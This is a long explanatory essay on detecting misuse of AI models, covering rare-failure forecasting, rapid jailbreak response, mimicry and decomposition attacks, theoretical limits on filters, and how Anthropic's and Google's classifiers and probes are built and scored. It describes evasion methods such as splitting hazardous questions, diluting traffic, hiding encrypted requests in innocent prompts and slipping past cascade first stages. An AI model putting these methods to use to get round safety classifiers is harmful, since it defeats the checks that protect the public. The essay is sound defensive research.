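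That reduction alone would remove the case for the block, which also costs $100 million. The case would also disappear if the average blocked exchange were worth $100 to the researcher, or if catastrophic requests were ten times rarer. Nobody knows any of these quantities to within a factor of ten. A calculation made in good faith could therefore support either a total block or no block, and a company that chooses either is relying mostly on its judgement about extreme risks. It may reasonably lean towards caution, since under the rule a 1% chance of losing $1 billion is no worse than a certain loss of $10 million.

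The probability p is just as uncertain. Elkan warned that naive Bayes classifiers, a simple and common type, tend to rank cases correctly but give probabilities too close to 0 or 1. He advised finding a working threshold by experiment. A company can do this for fraud by checking how many past requests with a given score were fraudulent. Checking a probability of one in 100 million this way would take hundreds of millions of requests with known outcomes.

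### Estimating recall without known attacks

A company with no real catastrophic attacks to count can only test its detector on simulated ones. If the detector misses a fraction m of these, it has a (1 − m)ⁿ chance of catching all of n independent attempts. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for m gives about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. To be 95% confident of a catch rate of at least 99%, the company therefore needs the 300 tests without a miss mentioned earlier, and for 99.99% it needs 30,000.

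By the same rule, a company learns little from sampling its unflagged traffic. To establish that fewer than one unflagged exchange in 10 million is catastrophic, reviewers would have to read 30 million and find no catastrophic ones. At five minutes each, that would take 2.5 million hours, or well over a thousand years of work for one person.

The 300 simulated attacks may not be independent. Suppose they consist of 10 disguises, each used with 30 different questions. If each disguise works or fails regardless of the question, the company has run only 10 independent tests and can conclude only that the detector misses fewer than about 26% of disguises.

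The rule doesn't hold against an attacker who adapts, because it applies only to attacks drawn from the same population as the tests. Real attackers choose the requests most likely to get through. If the detector misses 1% of disguises, an attacker who can try 300 independent disguises and see which ones work has a 95% chance of finding at least one that does. The company needed the same number of tests to reach 95% confidence. Once the attacker finds a disguise that works, they can use it for every later request, and the average miss rate no longer matters. Banning attackers and hiding results from them makes this search harder, but their requests still aren't a random sample.

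### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses small tests, including ones that produce no harmful answers, to predict how often a model would give harmful answers in a much larger deployment. A model that refuses a request once may comply at least once if somebody sends it a thousand times. The paper therefore estimates the probability that each request will produce a harmful answer, then examines how the highest of these probabilities grows as more requests are added.

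They converted each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises as the request becomes more dangerous. For many kinds of data, the extreme values follow a simple pattern, in which the logarithm of the share of cases above a given score falls in a straight line. If Q(n) is the score that one request in n exceeds, then

log(1/n) = a × Q(n) + b

The researchers found a and b from the ten highest scores in a small test and extended the line to larger values of n. A test of 1,000 requests could then produce an estimate for the worst request in 100,000.

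The researchers tested the method by having a language model write 100,000 requests for information about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 86% of the time. Across all test sizes, 72% of forecasts were that close. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they could lead a company to release an unsafe model.

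In most of these tests, the researchers calculated the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes much less compute than sampling and judging whole answers. They also ran a smaller experiment with sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from 2024. In that experiment, 75% of their predictions about when the most effective request would succeed more than half the time were correct. They also found that many requests can add up to a high overall risk even when none of them works reliably.

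A company could use the same idea to test a detector by recording how far above the threshold each simulated attack scored. If the detector caught all 300 but several scored only just above the threshold, the company should worry more than if all of them scored far above it. The rule of three gives the same bound in both cases. Near misses could also serve as a warning while a service is running, and Jones and colleagues suggested tracking the highest probability seen in live traffic for this purpose.

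But the method has the same weakness as the rule of three when attackers adapt. Jones and colleagues assumed that the test requests and the later ones came from the same source, and they acknowledged that real adversaries may adjust to the model. They also extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude. A company that tested 1,000 requests and wanted to forecast the worst of 10 billion would have to extrapolate by seven.

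### Fixing weaknesses after the first sighting

A company can also accept that some attacks will succeed and try to learn from them quickly. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested this approach on six jailbreak strategies. They gave the defence one or a few successful examples of each strategy, and a language model then wrote about 1,000 imitations per strategy. Their best method was to retrain a small input classifier on these imitations and ordinary user requests.

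After one example of each strategy, new attacks of the same kind succeeded less than 1/240 as often as before, and altered versions that the classifier hadn't seen succeeded less than 1/15 as often. Attacks succeeded 12% of the time on average without the imitations, and about 1.3% of the time when the researchers used all 1,000. The retrained classifier refused only slightly more ordinary requests. The increase may be larger for requests from other sources, since the training and the test both used the same public collection of ChatGPT conversations.

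Rapid response, in which a company repairs its defences after noticing an attack, suits frequent abuse well. Suppose fraudsters try a new trick 1,000 times, and each attempt would succeed and cause a $200 loss if the company did nothing. If the company notices after 20 successes and its repair stops 93.6% of the remaining attempts, the average reduction Peng and colleagues measured on altered attacks, the total loss falls from $200,000 to about $16,500. But if the trick is used only once, for a biological attack, the company learns about it too late. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that rapid response may be inadequate where one harmful output can do great damage.

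Fixing a weakness after it is discovered can still help prevent a catastrophe if the discovery comes before the catastrophic attempt. Hobbyists may use a jailbreak for trivial purposes first, or a researcher may report it for a reward. Redwood Research proposed software that would read the forums where people share jailbreaks, test the latest ones and write new training examples for staff to approve. The AI company would also search recent traffic for similar requests. This system would need protection against people who plant false examples to corrupt the classifier, and it wouldn't find a method that a patient attacker had kept private.

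Peng and colleagues assumed that a company can recognise a successful jailbreak by examining the answer afterwards. This is reasonable for the strategies they tested, which are meant to elicit openly harmful answers. But if a dual-use request receives an ordinary answer, a later review may find nothing wrong, and the company then has no example to start a repair from.

Fixing safeguards after misuse has occurred is still normal practice. Anthropic writes that it used what it learned from each case in its September 2026 report to strengthen its safeguards. The same report describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malware and, if so, rebuilt the malware until they no longer did. Anthropic concludes that capable attackers can now, at least in theory, evade traditional security detections faster than defenders can produce them. If attackers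 learn to do the same to misuse classifiers, rapid repair will become less useful against frequent abuse too.

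## The limits on telling an imitator from an ordinary user

Attackers who rebuild malware until no security product detects it are using an old strategy. In the early 2000s, computer security researchers were already studying attackers who imitate normal behaviour. Their work, together with results from statistics and cryptography, shows the limits on what any detector can achieve and what attackers may have to give up to look normal.

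### Mimicry and spam

Some intrusion detectors learn how a program normally behaves and raise an alarm when it does anything else. Wagner and Soto (2002), in *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, examined a detector called pH, which checks the requests a program makes to the operating system for short sequences that never occur in normal use. They assumed the attacker knows how the detector works and has already taken control of the program. In their "mimicry attack", the attacker does the damage using only sequences the detector accepts as normal, adding harmless requests as padding.

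Wagner and Soto took an existing attack on a file server and used a computer search to look for a version that the detector pH would accept. At first they found none, because some steps of the attack never occurred in the server's normal behaviour. They then dropped those steps, so that the attack made one harmful change chosen in advance instead of giving free control of the machine. This time the search found a version with no abnormal sequences. They checked it against a record of normal behaviour but never ran it on a protected machine. They also tested only one attack, one server program and one detector, and they acknowledged that this established a risk but not its size.

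Spam filters face a similar opponent. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treats filtering as a game between a classifier and an adversary. The classifier loses a little when it misses spam and much more when it blocks a legitimate message. The adversary gains when spam gets through but loses something with every change it makes, so it disguises a message only if the gain exceeds the loss. For example, a spammer won't alter an email so much that it no longer sells the product.

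Dalvi and colleagues tested spam classifiers on 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages from a linguistics mailing list. An ordinary classifier missed 94 of the spam messages. When a simulated spammer could add up to 20 words to each message, it missed all 481. The researchers then built an adapted classifier that accounted for the possibility that an innocent-looking message was disguised spam. Against the same attack, it missed 93 spam messages and blocked no legitimate ones. When the spammer instead replaced words with synonyms, the ordinary classifier missed 408 messages and the adapted one missed 164.

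The adapted classifier did this well because it knew the spammer's costs and strategy. In a longer contest, neither side gained a lasting advantage. Words that disguised spam in one round stopped working in the next, then worked again once the spammer had switched to others. The spammer also knew everything about the original classifier. Lowd and Meek's *Adversarial Learning* calls that assumption unrealistic and studies how attackers could learn about a classifier they can't inspect.

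An imitator's dual-use question may contain nothing that distinguishes it from an ordinary user's, in which case no classifier can identify the misuse from the question alone. Spam is easier to detect because it still contains a sales pitch when padded with extra words, and a better classifier can find that pitch.

### A ceiling on every detector

Total variation distance is a statistical measure of how much two kinds of traffic differ. For any set of possible exchanges, the share of malicious traffic that falls in the set may differ from the share of benign traffic that does. The distance is the largest such difference over all possible sets. It is 0 if the two kinds of traffic are identical and 1 if they never overlap.

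A detector with a fixed threshold also picks out a set, namely the exchanges it flags. Its recall and false positive rate are the shares of malicious and benign traffic in that set. The difference between the two can't exceed the largest difference that any set produces, so

recall − false positive rate ≤ total variation distance

The limit also applies to a detector that makes some decisions at random, because such a detector averages over several such sets. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) uses this inequality, which follows from Le Cam's lemma, to study how well software can distinguish machine-written text from human writing. The same mathematics applies to distinguishing malicious requests from benign ones.

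Suppose the distance is 0.3 and the company can tolerate a false positive rate of 0.05%. Recall then can't exceed 30.05%, whether the detector is a list of keywords, a frontier model or a human expert reading the same text. Actual recall may be far lower. It gets close to 30% only if nearly a third of malicious exchanges contain something that honest users almost never write. If the scores follow the bell curves assumed earlier, recall can reach only about 0.6%.

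The inequality limits recall but not precision. If 1% of malicious exchanges contain something no honest user would write, a detector that flags only those exchanges will never raise a false alarm, but it will miss the other 99%.

*Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) showed a related limit on the AUC. For a distance d, the AUC is at most ½ + d − d²/2, which is 0.755 when d is 0.3. By the same formula, Llama Guard 3's AUC of 0.60 on decomposed requests means that the distance in that test was at least 0.11. It could have been much larger, since a better detector might have found differences that Llama Guard missed. A detector's failure therefore never proves that attackers are indistinguishable from honest users. The theory shows what follows if attackers imitate honest users well, but experiments are needed to measure how well they do it.

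*AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) points out that such results also depart from practice by treating each side as a single, known distribution. The honest users of an AI service differ widely, and an attacker needs to resemble only some of them. Suppose that one exchange in 10,000 concerns virology, and that an attacker imitates virologists so closely that the distance between the attacker's traffic and theirs is 0.1. The company can still catch the attacker by flagging all virology exchanges, with an overall false positive rate of 0.01%. But if it wants to avoid flagging honest virologists, the limit applies within their group. To catch 90% of such attackers, it must flag at least 80% of honest virology exchanges.

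### When more information helps

The information a detector receives limits how well it can tell an imitator from an ordinary user. A company can raise that limit by giving the detector more information, for instance by linking several exchanges to one user, but not by training a better classifier on the same text.

A detector that flags 10% of honest users' exchanges and 40% of an attacker's would be too inaccurate to judge a single exchange. Over 185 exchanges, though, an honest user would collect about 18 flags and an attacker about 74, so a rule that reports anyone with more than 46 flags would rarely misclassify either.

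Chakraborty and colleagues give a general formula for this effect. If the distance for one exchange is d, then for n independent exchanges it is at least

1 − 2e^(−nd²/2)

For a distance of 0.3 and 185 exchanges, this comes to 0.9995, so some detector could have a miss rate and a false positive rate that add up to 0.05%.

Because the formula contains d², reducing the distance from 0.3 to 0.03 raises the number of exchanges needed for the same guarantee to about 18,400. An attacker can do this by dilution, sending nine ordinary requests for every harmful one. The flagging detector would then need 100 times as many exchanges to be equally reliable. Since a tenth of those would be harmful, the attacker could send about ten times as many harmful requests before detection became that reliable, but would have to send thousands of ordinary ones as cover.

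A short campaign is also hard to detect. If each exchange has a distance of d, the distance for n exchanges can't exceed n × d. For an attacker who needs only ten exchanges, each with a distance of 0.01, the total is at most 0.1. Even if a detector linked all ten perfectly, its recall would be about 10% or less at any tolerable false positive rate.

The formula for long histories also assumes that exchanges are independent, and a consistent cover story breaks that assumption. An imitator might copy an entire research project, asking each question in the order a real laboratory would. Detection then depends on the distance between the imitator's whole history and a real laboratory's, which could remain small however many exchanges the company links. Keeping up such a story takes knowledge and effort, though, and one slip may expose it.

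When a longer record doesn't help, evidence from outside the conversation can, such as a check that a laboratory exists. Sun and colleagues study attackers with accounts that the service can't link. They prove that no score computed from the requests alone can show which accounts are pooling their answers. In *When Local Monitors Miss Compositional Harm*, Hu and Wang (2026) apply the total variation limit to monitors that receive one fragment of an AI agent's work at a time. They warn that even a monitor that receives all the work can fail if the harm is in a form it can't read.

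### The price of imitation

An attacker needs to get useful answers as well as avoid detection. Someone who asks only what an honest virologist would ask gets only the answers the virologist would get. Close imitation can therefore force an attacker to ask for less, accept vaguer answers or do more of the work alone. This is the main reason to think that detectors can be useful even against people who know how to avoid them.

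Wagner and Soto had to give up free control of the machine to get past pH. Fraudsters also have to limit what they do to avoid detection. *Adversarial classification* (2018) describes how they may learn that a huge transaction attracts attention and switch to smaller, more frequent ones.

Splitting a harmful act into smaller ones helps an attacker avoid detection only if the chance of catching each act falls fast enough with its size. Suppose a bank has a 50% chance of catching one large fraudulent payment. If the fraudster splits it into 100 small payments and the bank has an independent 1% chance of catching each, its chance of catching at least one rises to 63%. If the chance for each payment is only 0.1%, that falls to about 10%. The bank also has to connect the payments to one person, or it may stop one and let the other 99 through.

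Having to imitate ordinary users hinders an attacker most when the harmful project depends on a question that honest people never ask. The attacker must then risk asking it or solve that part without help. This stops a novice more reliably than an expert, because the novice can't solve it alone. The defender also benefits when the attacker has to replace one detailed answer with many vague ones, provided that the company can link the requests.

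An attacker with a truly dual-use question may lose nothing by imitating an ordinary user. If the attacker needs exactly what a vaccine researcher needs, they can ask the researcher's question and get the full answer. An expert who lacks one crucial idea may also lose little by asking for it in general terms. Other attackers can use a textbook or an openly available model to fill in the details that a general answer leaves out.

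Whether the work of disguising requests deters an attacker also depends on motive. The spammer in Dalvi and colleagues' game gives up when the disguise costs more than a sale is worth. Somebody planning a mass killing may accept months of extra work, which protects people only if it makes the attack fail or delays it long enough for somebody to notice. An attacker who loses much of the model's help may still be a serious threat. Suppose that unrestricted use of a model would raise an attacker's chance of success from 1% to 10%, and that having to disguise requests removes half of that gain. The chance would still be 5.5%, more than five times what it was without the model.

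Wagner and Soto supposed that their reduced attack might satisfy an attacker as well as the original. To judge how much evasion limits an attacker, a defender should therefore measure the harm the attacker can still do, not how much of the original plan the attacker had to change. Tests with paid attackers have measured how much capability some attackers lose when they evade a classifier.

### Harmful knowledge from permitted answers

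Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024) argue in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* that safety tests are designed to catch the wrong kind of failure. Most tests check whether a model ever produces a forbidden answer, but an attacker who uses decomposition may never need one. Glukhov and colleagues call this attacker an inferential adversary and measure how much the attacker has learned.

The experiment used multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology and chemistry that Llama Guard 3 flagged as unsafe. A small language model acted as the attacker and questioned a larger model, while Llama Guard 3 filtered both requests and replies. In one version, the small model split each hazardous question into innocent-looking parts and combined the answers. In the other, it used an established automated method to search for a jailbreak.

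The researchers recorded how confident the small model was in the correct answer before and after the attack. If these probabilities are p and q, the leakage score is

q × log(q/p)

The ratio q/p measures how much the attacker's confidence grew. Multiplying this ratio by q gives more weight to attackers who end up close to certain. A rise from 10% to 90% scores 100 times as high as a rise from 0.1% to 0.9%, although confidence grew ninefold in both cases.

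| Attacker's model | Subject | Leakage from split questions | Leakage from jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Biology | 0.95 | 0.43 |
| Llama 8B | Biology | 0.59 | 0.28 |
| Mistral 7B | Chemistry | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| Llama 8B | Chemistry | 0.38 | 0.16 |

With natural logarithms, a rise in confidence from 25% to about 81% would score 0.95. Splitting the questions leaked more in all four comparisons, though the Mistral chemistry difference could easily be due to chance. The filter also flagged fewer exchanges per attack when the questions were split, an average of 0.03 to 0.34 compared with 0.13 to 2.07 for the jailbreaks. An attack typically took six exchanges.

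In these results, the less suspicious method also taught the attacker more, which undermines the idea that attackers always give something up by imitating ordinary users. But multiple-choice questions make the attacker's job easier because they list the possible answers. Real attackers have no such list, and they may know a fact without being able to use it in a laboratory. The jailbreak search also had a harder task, because it had to get a clear answer to the question itself, which the filter was likely to block.

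Glukhov and colleagues then ask what a defence must do to guarantee that leakage stays low. They prove that if a defence limits the expected leakage from any single answer to ε, k answers can leak at most k × ε, plus an amount that depends on how the answers are related. If that extra amount is zero, a company can keep the total over k answers below a chosen limit by allowing each answer at most 1/k of that limit.

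One defence that meets this guarantee returns the model's real answer with probability t and an empty reply otherwise, where t is ε divided by the most that any single answer could leak. Suppose that maximum is 0.5, and the company will tolerate a total leak of 0.5 over 100 questions. Each answer may then leak 0.005 on average, so t is 0.005 / 0.5, or 1%. The model would answer only one question in 100 on the topics concerned, making it 1% as useful to honest users there.

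A more general theorem limits how much honest users can learn under any defence that gives this guarantee. The limit is stricter the more their interests overlap with the attacker's. If the attacker wants information about viruses, for example, a virologist could lose access to almost everything they want to know, while a historian might lose very little.

The trade-off is this severe partly because the guarantee covers the worst attacker and the worst set of questions, and because the defence in the example keeps no record of earlier conversations. A company that could link a user's conversations might answer normally until that user reached a limit, and it might give verified laboratories a higher limit. But no company could calculate the real limits, because it would need a list of every forbidden conclusion and would have to know what each attacker already believed.

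### Evidence that a filter can't unlock in time

A detector can fail even when its input contains the evidence it needs, if extracting that evidence takes too much computing. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that filters on language models can fail in this way.

Their main result concerns a filter that reads prompts before they reach the model. The filter must let ordinary prompts through and run much faster than the model. Its designers can send the model test prompts but can't examine its internal workings. The proof also assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are mathematical puzzles that are quick to create but take a set amount of computing to solve, even with many machines working in parallel.

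In the proof, the attacker encrypts a harmful request so that only someone who solves a puzzle can read it. The attacker then hides the puzzle and the encrypted request inside an ordinary-looking prompt. To do this, the attacker takes a program that writes innocent prompts by using random numbers to choose words, and replaces those numbers with encrypted data that looks just as random. A specially built model recovers the data, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out. The filter doesn't have enough time to solve the puzzle, so it can't distinguish the prompt from an innocent one.

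A filter with enough computing time could solve the puzzle, so more computing would help here, unlike in the total variation argument. Ball and colleagues prove two further theorems in which the attacker either shares a secret key with the model or uses the model's public key. In both cases, even a filter that uses more computing time than the model fails, under standard assumptions about encryption.

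The paper also proves a result about filters that read the model's answers. The proof requires a specially built model and a specially built rule for which answers are harmful, which the filter can't consult. The theorem therefore applies to harm that is hard to recognise by reading. The paper's example is a business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending that a company exclude certain kinds of client. The paper acknowledges that an output filter is trivial to build if harmful answers are easy to recognise.

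These theorems rule out a general way to build fast, external filters that work on every possible model, but they don't show that the filters on today's commercial models fail. The proofs rely on models that decode hidden messages and act on them. Ball and colleagues concede that the model in their main result may be contrived, but argue that weaknesses that looked artificial have led to real attacks, such as the 2016 theft of more than $60 million in the cryptocurrency Ethereum. That is a good reason to look for such behaviour in models, but it isn't evidence that any commercial model has it.

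Ball and colleagues prove that, for some models, harmful prompts can't be filtered without access to the model's internals. They also claim that such filtering is impossible in principle, which their theorem doesn't show. They conclude that a model's intelligence can't be separated from its judgement, so safety can't depend on outside filters alone.

Developers can also avoid some of the theorems' assumptions. A probe, a small classifier that reads the guarded model's internal activations, has access that filters lack in the theorems. An output classifier could catch an openly harmful answer even if the prompt looked innocent. An offline monitor might have time to solve the puzzle, but only after the user had received the answer. If developers train their own models, the kind of model in these proofs would most plausibly appear because somebody had tampered with the training. An attacker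 posing as a vaccine researcher doesn't need such a model, because an ordinary one will answer the question as written.

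## How classifiers are built and how they score on fixed test sets

Developers have to build and test classifiers to learn how well today's designs detect harmful requests that imitate benign ones, because theorems alone can't show this. The cheapest way to test a classifier is on a fixed test set, a collection of harmful and benign examples that researchers label in advance and don't change in response to the classifier. The best-documented design is Anthropic's Constitutional Classifier, which the company has since rebuilt to cost much less.

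### From written rules to training examples

Developers can't collect thousands of real requests for help with chemical weapons, so Sharma and colleagues had language models write them. They started from a "constitution", a plain-English list of prohibited and permitted content. Their chemical weapons version prohibits, for example, help with acquiring or producing the most tightly controlled chemicals. The permitted list includes harmless chemistry, such as how batteries work, and everyday requests unrelated to chemistry. It also includes harmful requests on other subjects, such as counterfeiting money, so that the classifier learns to flag only chemical weapons.

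A "helpful-only" model, which Anthropic trained to answer requests without regard to harm, then wrote requests in every category and answered them. Another model removed accidental refusals. Each remaining example has the label of the list it came from, so nobody had to label them by hand.

The next step, augmentation, changes the form of an example but keeps its meaning. The researchers translated and paraphrased the examples, varied the system prompt, wrapped requests in known jailbreaks and combined these changes. Classifiers trained on more kinds of change generally detected more attacks. They also added a pool of ordinary requests and replies, collected from contractors rather than from customers' conversations.

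Adding the examples written from the permitted list improved robustness by more than 40%, even though the classifier already had the benign pool. A classifier that scores harmless chemistry too highly needs a high threshold to avoid constant false alarms, and a high threshold lets attacks through.

The researchers left one source of examples out of the training data for the chemical weapons classifiers. It consisted of new attacks and benign requests on dangerous subjects, all generated by a model. The benign requests were so similar to prohibited content that they made the training labels unreliable. Harmful requests that imitate benign ones would be hard to tell apart from benign requests for the same reason.

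### Stopping a reply midway

The input classifier is a language model fine-tuned to complete a sentence saying whether the conversation is harmful. The output classifier must produce an estimate after every token, so it has an extra layer that converts the model's internal state into a score, z. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns the score into a probability.

Let y be 1 if the finished reply is harmful and 0 if it is harmless, and let p_t be the estimated probability of harm after t tokens. For a reply of T tokens, training minimises

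loss = λ × L_text + Σ BCE(y, p_t), summed over t = 1 to T

BCE is binary cross-entropy, a penalty of −log(p) when the reply is harmful and −log(1 − p) when it is harmless. L_text, weighted by λ, is the usual penalty for predicting the next word badly, and it keeps the model from losing its general language ability.

Suppose a harmful reply has three tokens and the estimates are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.9. The penalties are 2.3, 0.9 and 0.1. Training corrects the first estimate most, which pushes the classifier to recognise early that a reply will be harmful.

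A system that has stopped a reply can't restart it, so the highest estimate so far determines what the user sees. Sharma and colleagues got better results using this running maximum instead of p_t. But training on the maximum corrects only the estimate for the highest-scoring token, which can make training unstable, so they began with the separate estimates and shifted gradually to the maximum over the first three-quarters of training.

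The researchers also checked whether the classifier stops replies soon enough. The system blocked 96.7% of 10,000 replies to jailbreak attempts. They cut each reply that the output classifier had blocked at the point where the user would have stopped seeing text. The visible part was already harmful in 117 cases, or 1.17% of all attempts.

### What the 95% figure measures

The main test used 5,681 jailbreak attempts built with methods the researchers kept out of the training data. Some of the methods were new, and others were designed to get past classifiers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 14% of the attempts without classifiers and more than 95% with them.

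All the attempts were aimed at the same ten questions about chemical weapons, so the test covers few goals, though it includes many ways of disguising them. The researchers also discarded any attempt whose answer differed too much from the answer to the original question. This ensured that every remaining attempt was harmful, but it removed requests for one innocent-looking part of a project or for something only related to it. The 95% figure therefore measures detection of harmful questions asked in unusual forms, and is weak evidence about detection of dual-use questions asked in plain English.

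The input classifier receives instructions with each conversation to flag text it can't understand, and to pass a conversation that could conceivably conceal a weapon recipe if nothing about it looks suspicious. This rule is reasonable for a chatbot with millions of honest users, but it also helps a malicious user who imitates them well.

The classifiers produced false positives much more often on advanced chemistry. They flagged 1.5% of chemistry questions from MMLU, a general exam for language models, and 26.05% of those from GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions. In chemistry conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT logs, they blocked 3.4% of requests that the model itself had not refused.

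Larger classifiers generally flagged fewer of the exam questions at the same level of robustness. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the errors on hard chemistry questions mainly reflect the classifiers' limited ability and should become less common as models improve. This is plausible for questions that are difficult but clearly harmless, though not for dual-use ones.

### Judging the request and the reply together

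Separate input and output classifiers each see only half of an exchange. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) identifies two kinds of attack that exploit this. One scatters a harmful question through benign material and has the model reassemble it. The other gets the model to reply in substitute terms that look harmless to anyone who hasn't read the request.

The pair was replaced with an exchange classifier, which judges the request and then judges the reply in the context of that request, one batch of tokens at a time. It needed no special training because the existing input classifier worked well on whole exchanges. It used about 50% more compute than the pair because a larger model had to read the replies. Paid attackers found serious weaknesses in it less often than in the pair.

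An exchange classifier, which judges the request and reply together, helps when each looks innocent alone but the two look harmful in combination. It doesn't help with dual-use questions, because even the combination looks innocent.

To reduce the cost, the researchers built a cascade, in which a cheap classifier screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a better classifier. If the first stage costs C₁ per exchange, the second costs C₂ and a share f of exchanges reaches it, the average cost is

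C = C₁ + f × C₂

The first stage used about a third as much compute as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. Average compute was therefore 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of what running the second stage on all traffic would use. The two-stage design and other improvements together cut the exchange classifier's compute by a factor of 5.4. A newer, more efficient second-stage model alone accounted for a threefold reduction.

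Honest users don't notice when the first stage flags an exchange for the second, so the first stage's threshold can be low enough to flag one exchange in ten. But the second stage, which takes more compute, only checks flagged exchanges, so an attacker who finds a disguise that fools the first stage doesn't need to fool the second. If the first stage flags 95% of attacks and the second flags 90% of those, the cascade catches only 85.5% of attacks.

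### Probes

A cheaper first stage is a probe. As a language model processes text, it computes a long list of numbers for every token at each of its layers. These activations contain much of the information that the model has extracted from the text. A linear probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results:

p_t = σ(W · ψ_t + b)

Here ψ_t is the list of activations at token t, W is the list of weights and b is a constant. The best version in the 2026 paper used activations from all layers.

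The guarded model computes these activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. For Gemma 3 27B, an openly available Google model, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues calculate that a probe that reads every layer needs about 377,000 operations per token. Even a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion operations per token, more than 20,000 times as many.

A probe that judges every token separately can raise an alarm over one odd word. The researchers therefore averaged the raw score, z_t = W · ψ_t + b, over the latest M tokens during training:

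z̄_t = (z_t + z_(t−1) + … + z_(t−M+1)) / M

The classifier averaged the scores of the last 16 tokens (M = 16). If 15 tokens score −4 and one scores 8, the single token alone would give a harm probability of 99.97%, but the average score of −3.25 gives 3.7%. In live use, an exponential moving average replaced this average because it stores one running number instead of the last 16 scores.

They also changed how much each position counts in training. Suppose two replies begin with the same harmless sentences and only one later becomes harmful. If every position counts equally, training pushes the probe towards a probability of 50% throughout the shared opening, because half the replies that begin this way are harmful. The researchers instead multiplied each position's penalty by

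w_t = exp(z̄_t / τ) / Σ exp(z̄_s / τ), summed over all positions s

With τ set to 1, as in the paper's experiments, a position scoring 2 counts about 400 times as much as one scoring −4. The probe can therefore give the harmless opening of a harmful reply a low score with almost no penalty, and score high only when the harmful part begins. A confident false alarm in a harmless reply is penalized heavily, which suits a system where one flag stops the reply.

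The test set contained about 7,000 exchanges from red teamers whose work was not used for training. The researchers set each classifier's threshold to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations. The best probe let through about 1.4% of attacks, fewer than the smaller of two separate classifiers and nearly as few as the larger one. It also flagged more benign scientific requests. A limit on false alarms in general conversation doesn't control false alarms among scientists, whom a biological attacker would imitate.

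Averaging the probe's score with a separate classifier's worked better than using either alone, and better than combining two separate classifiers. The separate classifiers' rankings of the attacks agreed more with each other than with the probe's, so the probe and a classifier could each correct some of the other's mistakes. The researchers chose the averaging weights on the test set itself, which would normally inflate the result, but equal weights did almost as well.

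In Anthropic's final system, a probe monitors every exchange, and about 5.5% of exchanges also go to a separate classifier. For those exchanges, the final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. The system uses about 3.5% as much computing as the older pair of classifiers.

### Retraining only the last layer

An earlier Anthropic study, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, tested another way to reuse the guarded model's computation. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues copied the model's final layer and retrained the copy to recognise requests about biological weapons. They left the earlier layers unchanged, so the model and the classifier could share nearly all the computation.

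They trained this version, several probes and several separate classifiers on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them harmful. The test set had about 6,500 harmful prompts, including roughly 2,500 from red teamers. They compared the classifiers by the area under the ROC curve, with the false positive rate on a logarithmic scale from 0.1% to 10%. This scale gives rates from 0.1% to 1% as much weight as rates from 1% to 10%, whereas in an ordinary AUC all rates below 1% take up only a hundredth of the horizontal axis.

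| Classifier | Approximate cost, as a share of the guarded model | Performance on the test |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained last layer | 4.25% | Similar to a separate classifier costing 25% |
| Probe with a running average | 0.1% | Between separate classifiers costing 2% and 9% |
| Probe averaging the whole prompt | 0.1% | Worse than a separate classifier costing 0.6% |

The compute figures for the retrained layer and the probes are illustrative, because Anthropic keeps the design of its models secret. Retraining more layers brought no clear improvement. The retrained layer and the running-average probe each cut compute more than tenfold, with little loss of performance, when used as the first stage of a cascade.

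Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warn that nobody had attacked these classifiers directly. The red teamers who supplied test prompts had been attacking different Claude models and didn't know about the probes. A probe may be easier to defeat than a separate classifier because it depends on the internal state of the model that the attacker is manipulating. The later red teaming of the 2026 system addressed only part of this concern because it tested a probe and a separate classifier together.

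### Google's tests with benign lookalikes

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes work at Google DeepMind that led to probes in Google's public Gemini models. The researchers studied cyberattacks because requests for help with them closely resemble requests for defensive security work and, to some extent, ordinary programming.

Their test sets separate easy benign cases, which are ordinary coding requests, from hard ones. The hard ones, called hard negatives, are innocent security requests that look like attacks, such as a request to review code for weaknesses. Security experts chose and labelled the hard negatives. The table compares Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the researchers simply instructed to classify the requests, with two probes. The researchers selected the first probe for further work, and the second is a basic design that averages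 over the whole text.

| Test set | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Selected probe | Basic probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Benign requests flagged** | | | |
| Ordinary coding | 0.3% | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Security lookalikes | 14.1% | 6.7% | 11.4% |
| Lookalike conversations | 19.7% | 11.5% | 8.2% |
| Very long coding prompts | 0.7% | 1.2% | 0.5% |
| **Attacks missed** | | | |
| Short, undisguised | 8.6% | 8.6% | 13.7% |
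| Hidden in very long prompts | 6.1% | 3.0% | 99.1% |
| Built up over a conversation | 13.5% | 26.3% | 63.3% |
| Wrapped in known jailbreaks | 8.7% | 2.4% | 70.5% |
| Rewritten as part of a story | 20.7% | 42.5% | 47.6% |

Flash flagged benign security lookalikes 47 times as often as ordinary coding requests. Suppose that one request in 1,000 is malicious and that Flash catches 91.4% of attacks, its rate on short ones. Its precision would be about 23% if all the benign requests were ordinary coding, but about 0.6% if they were all security lookalikes.

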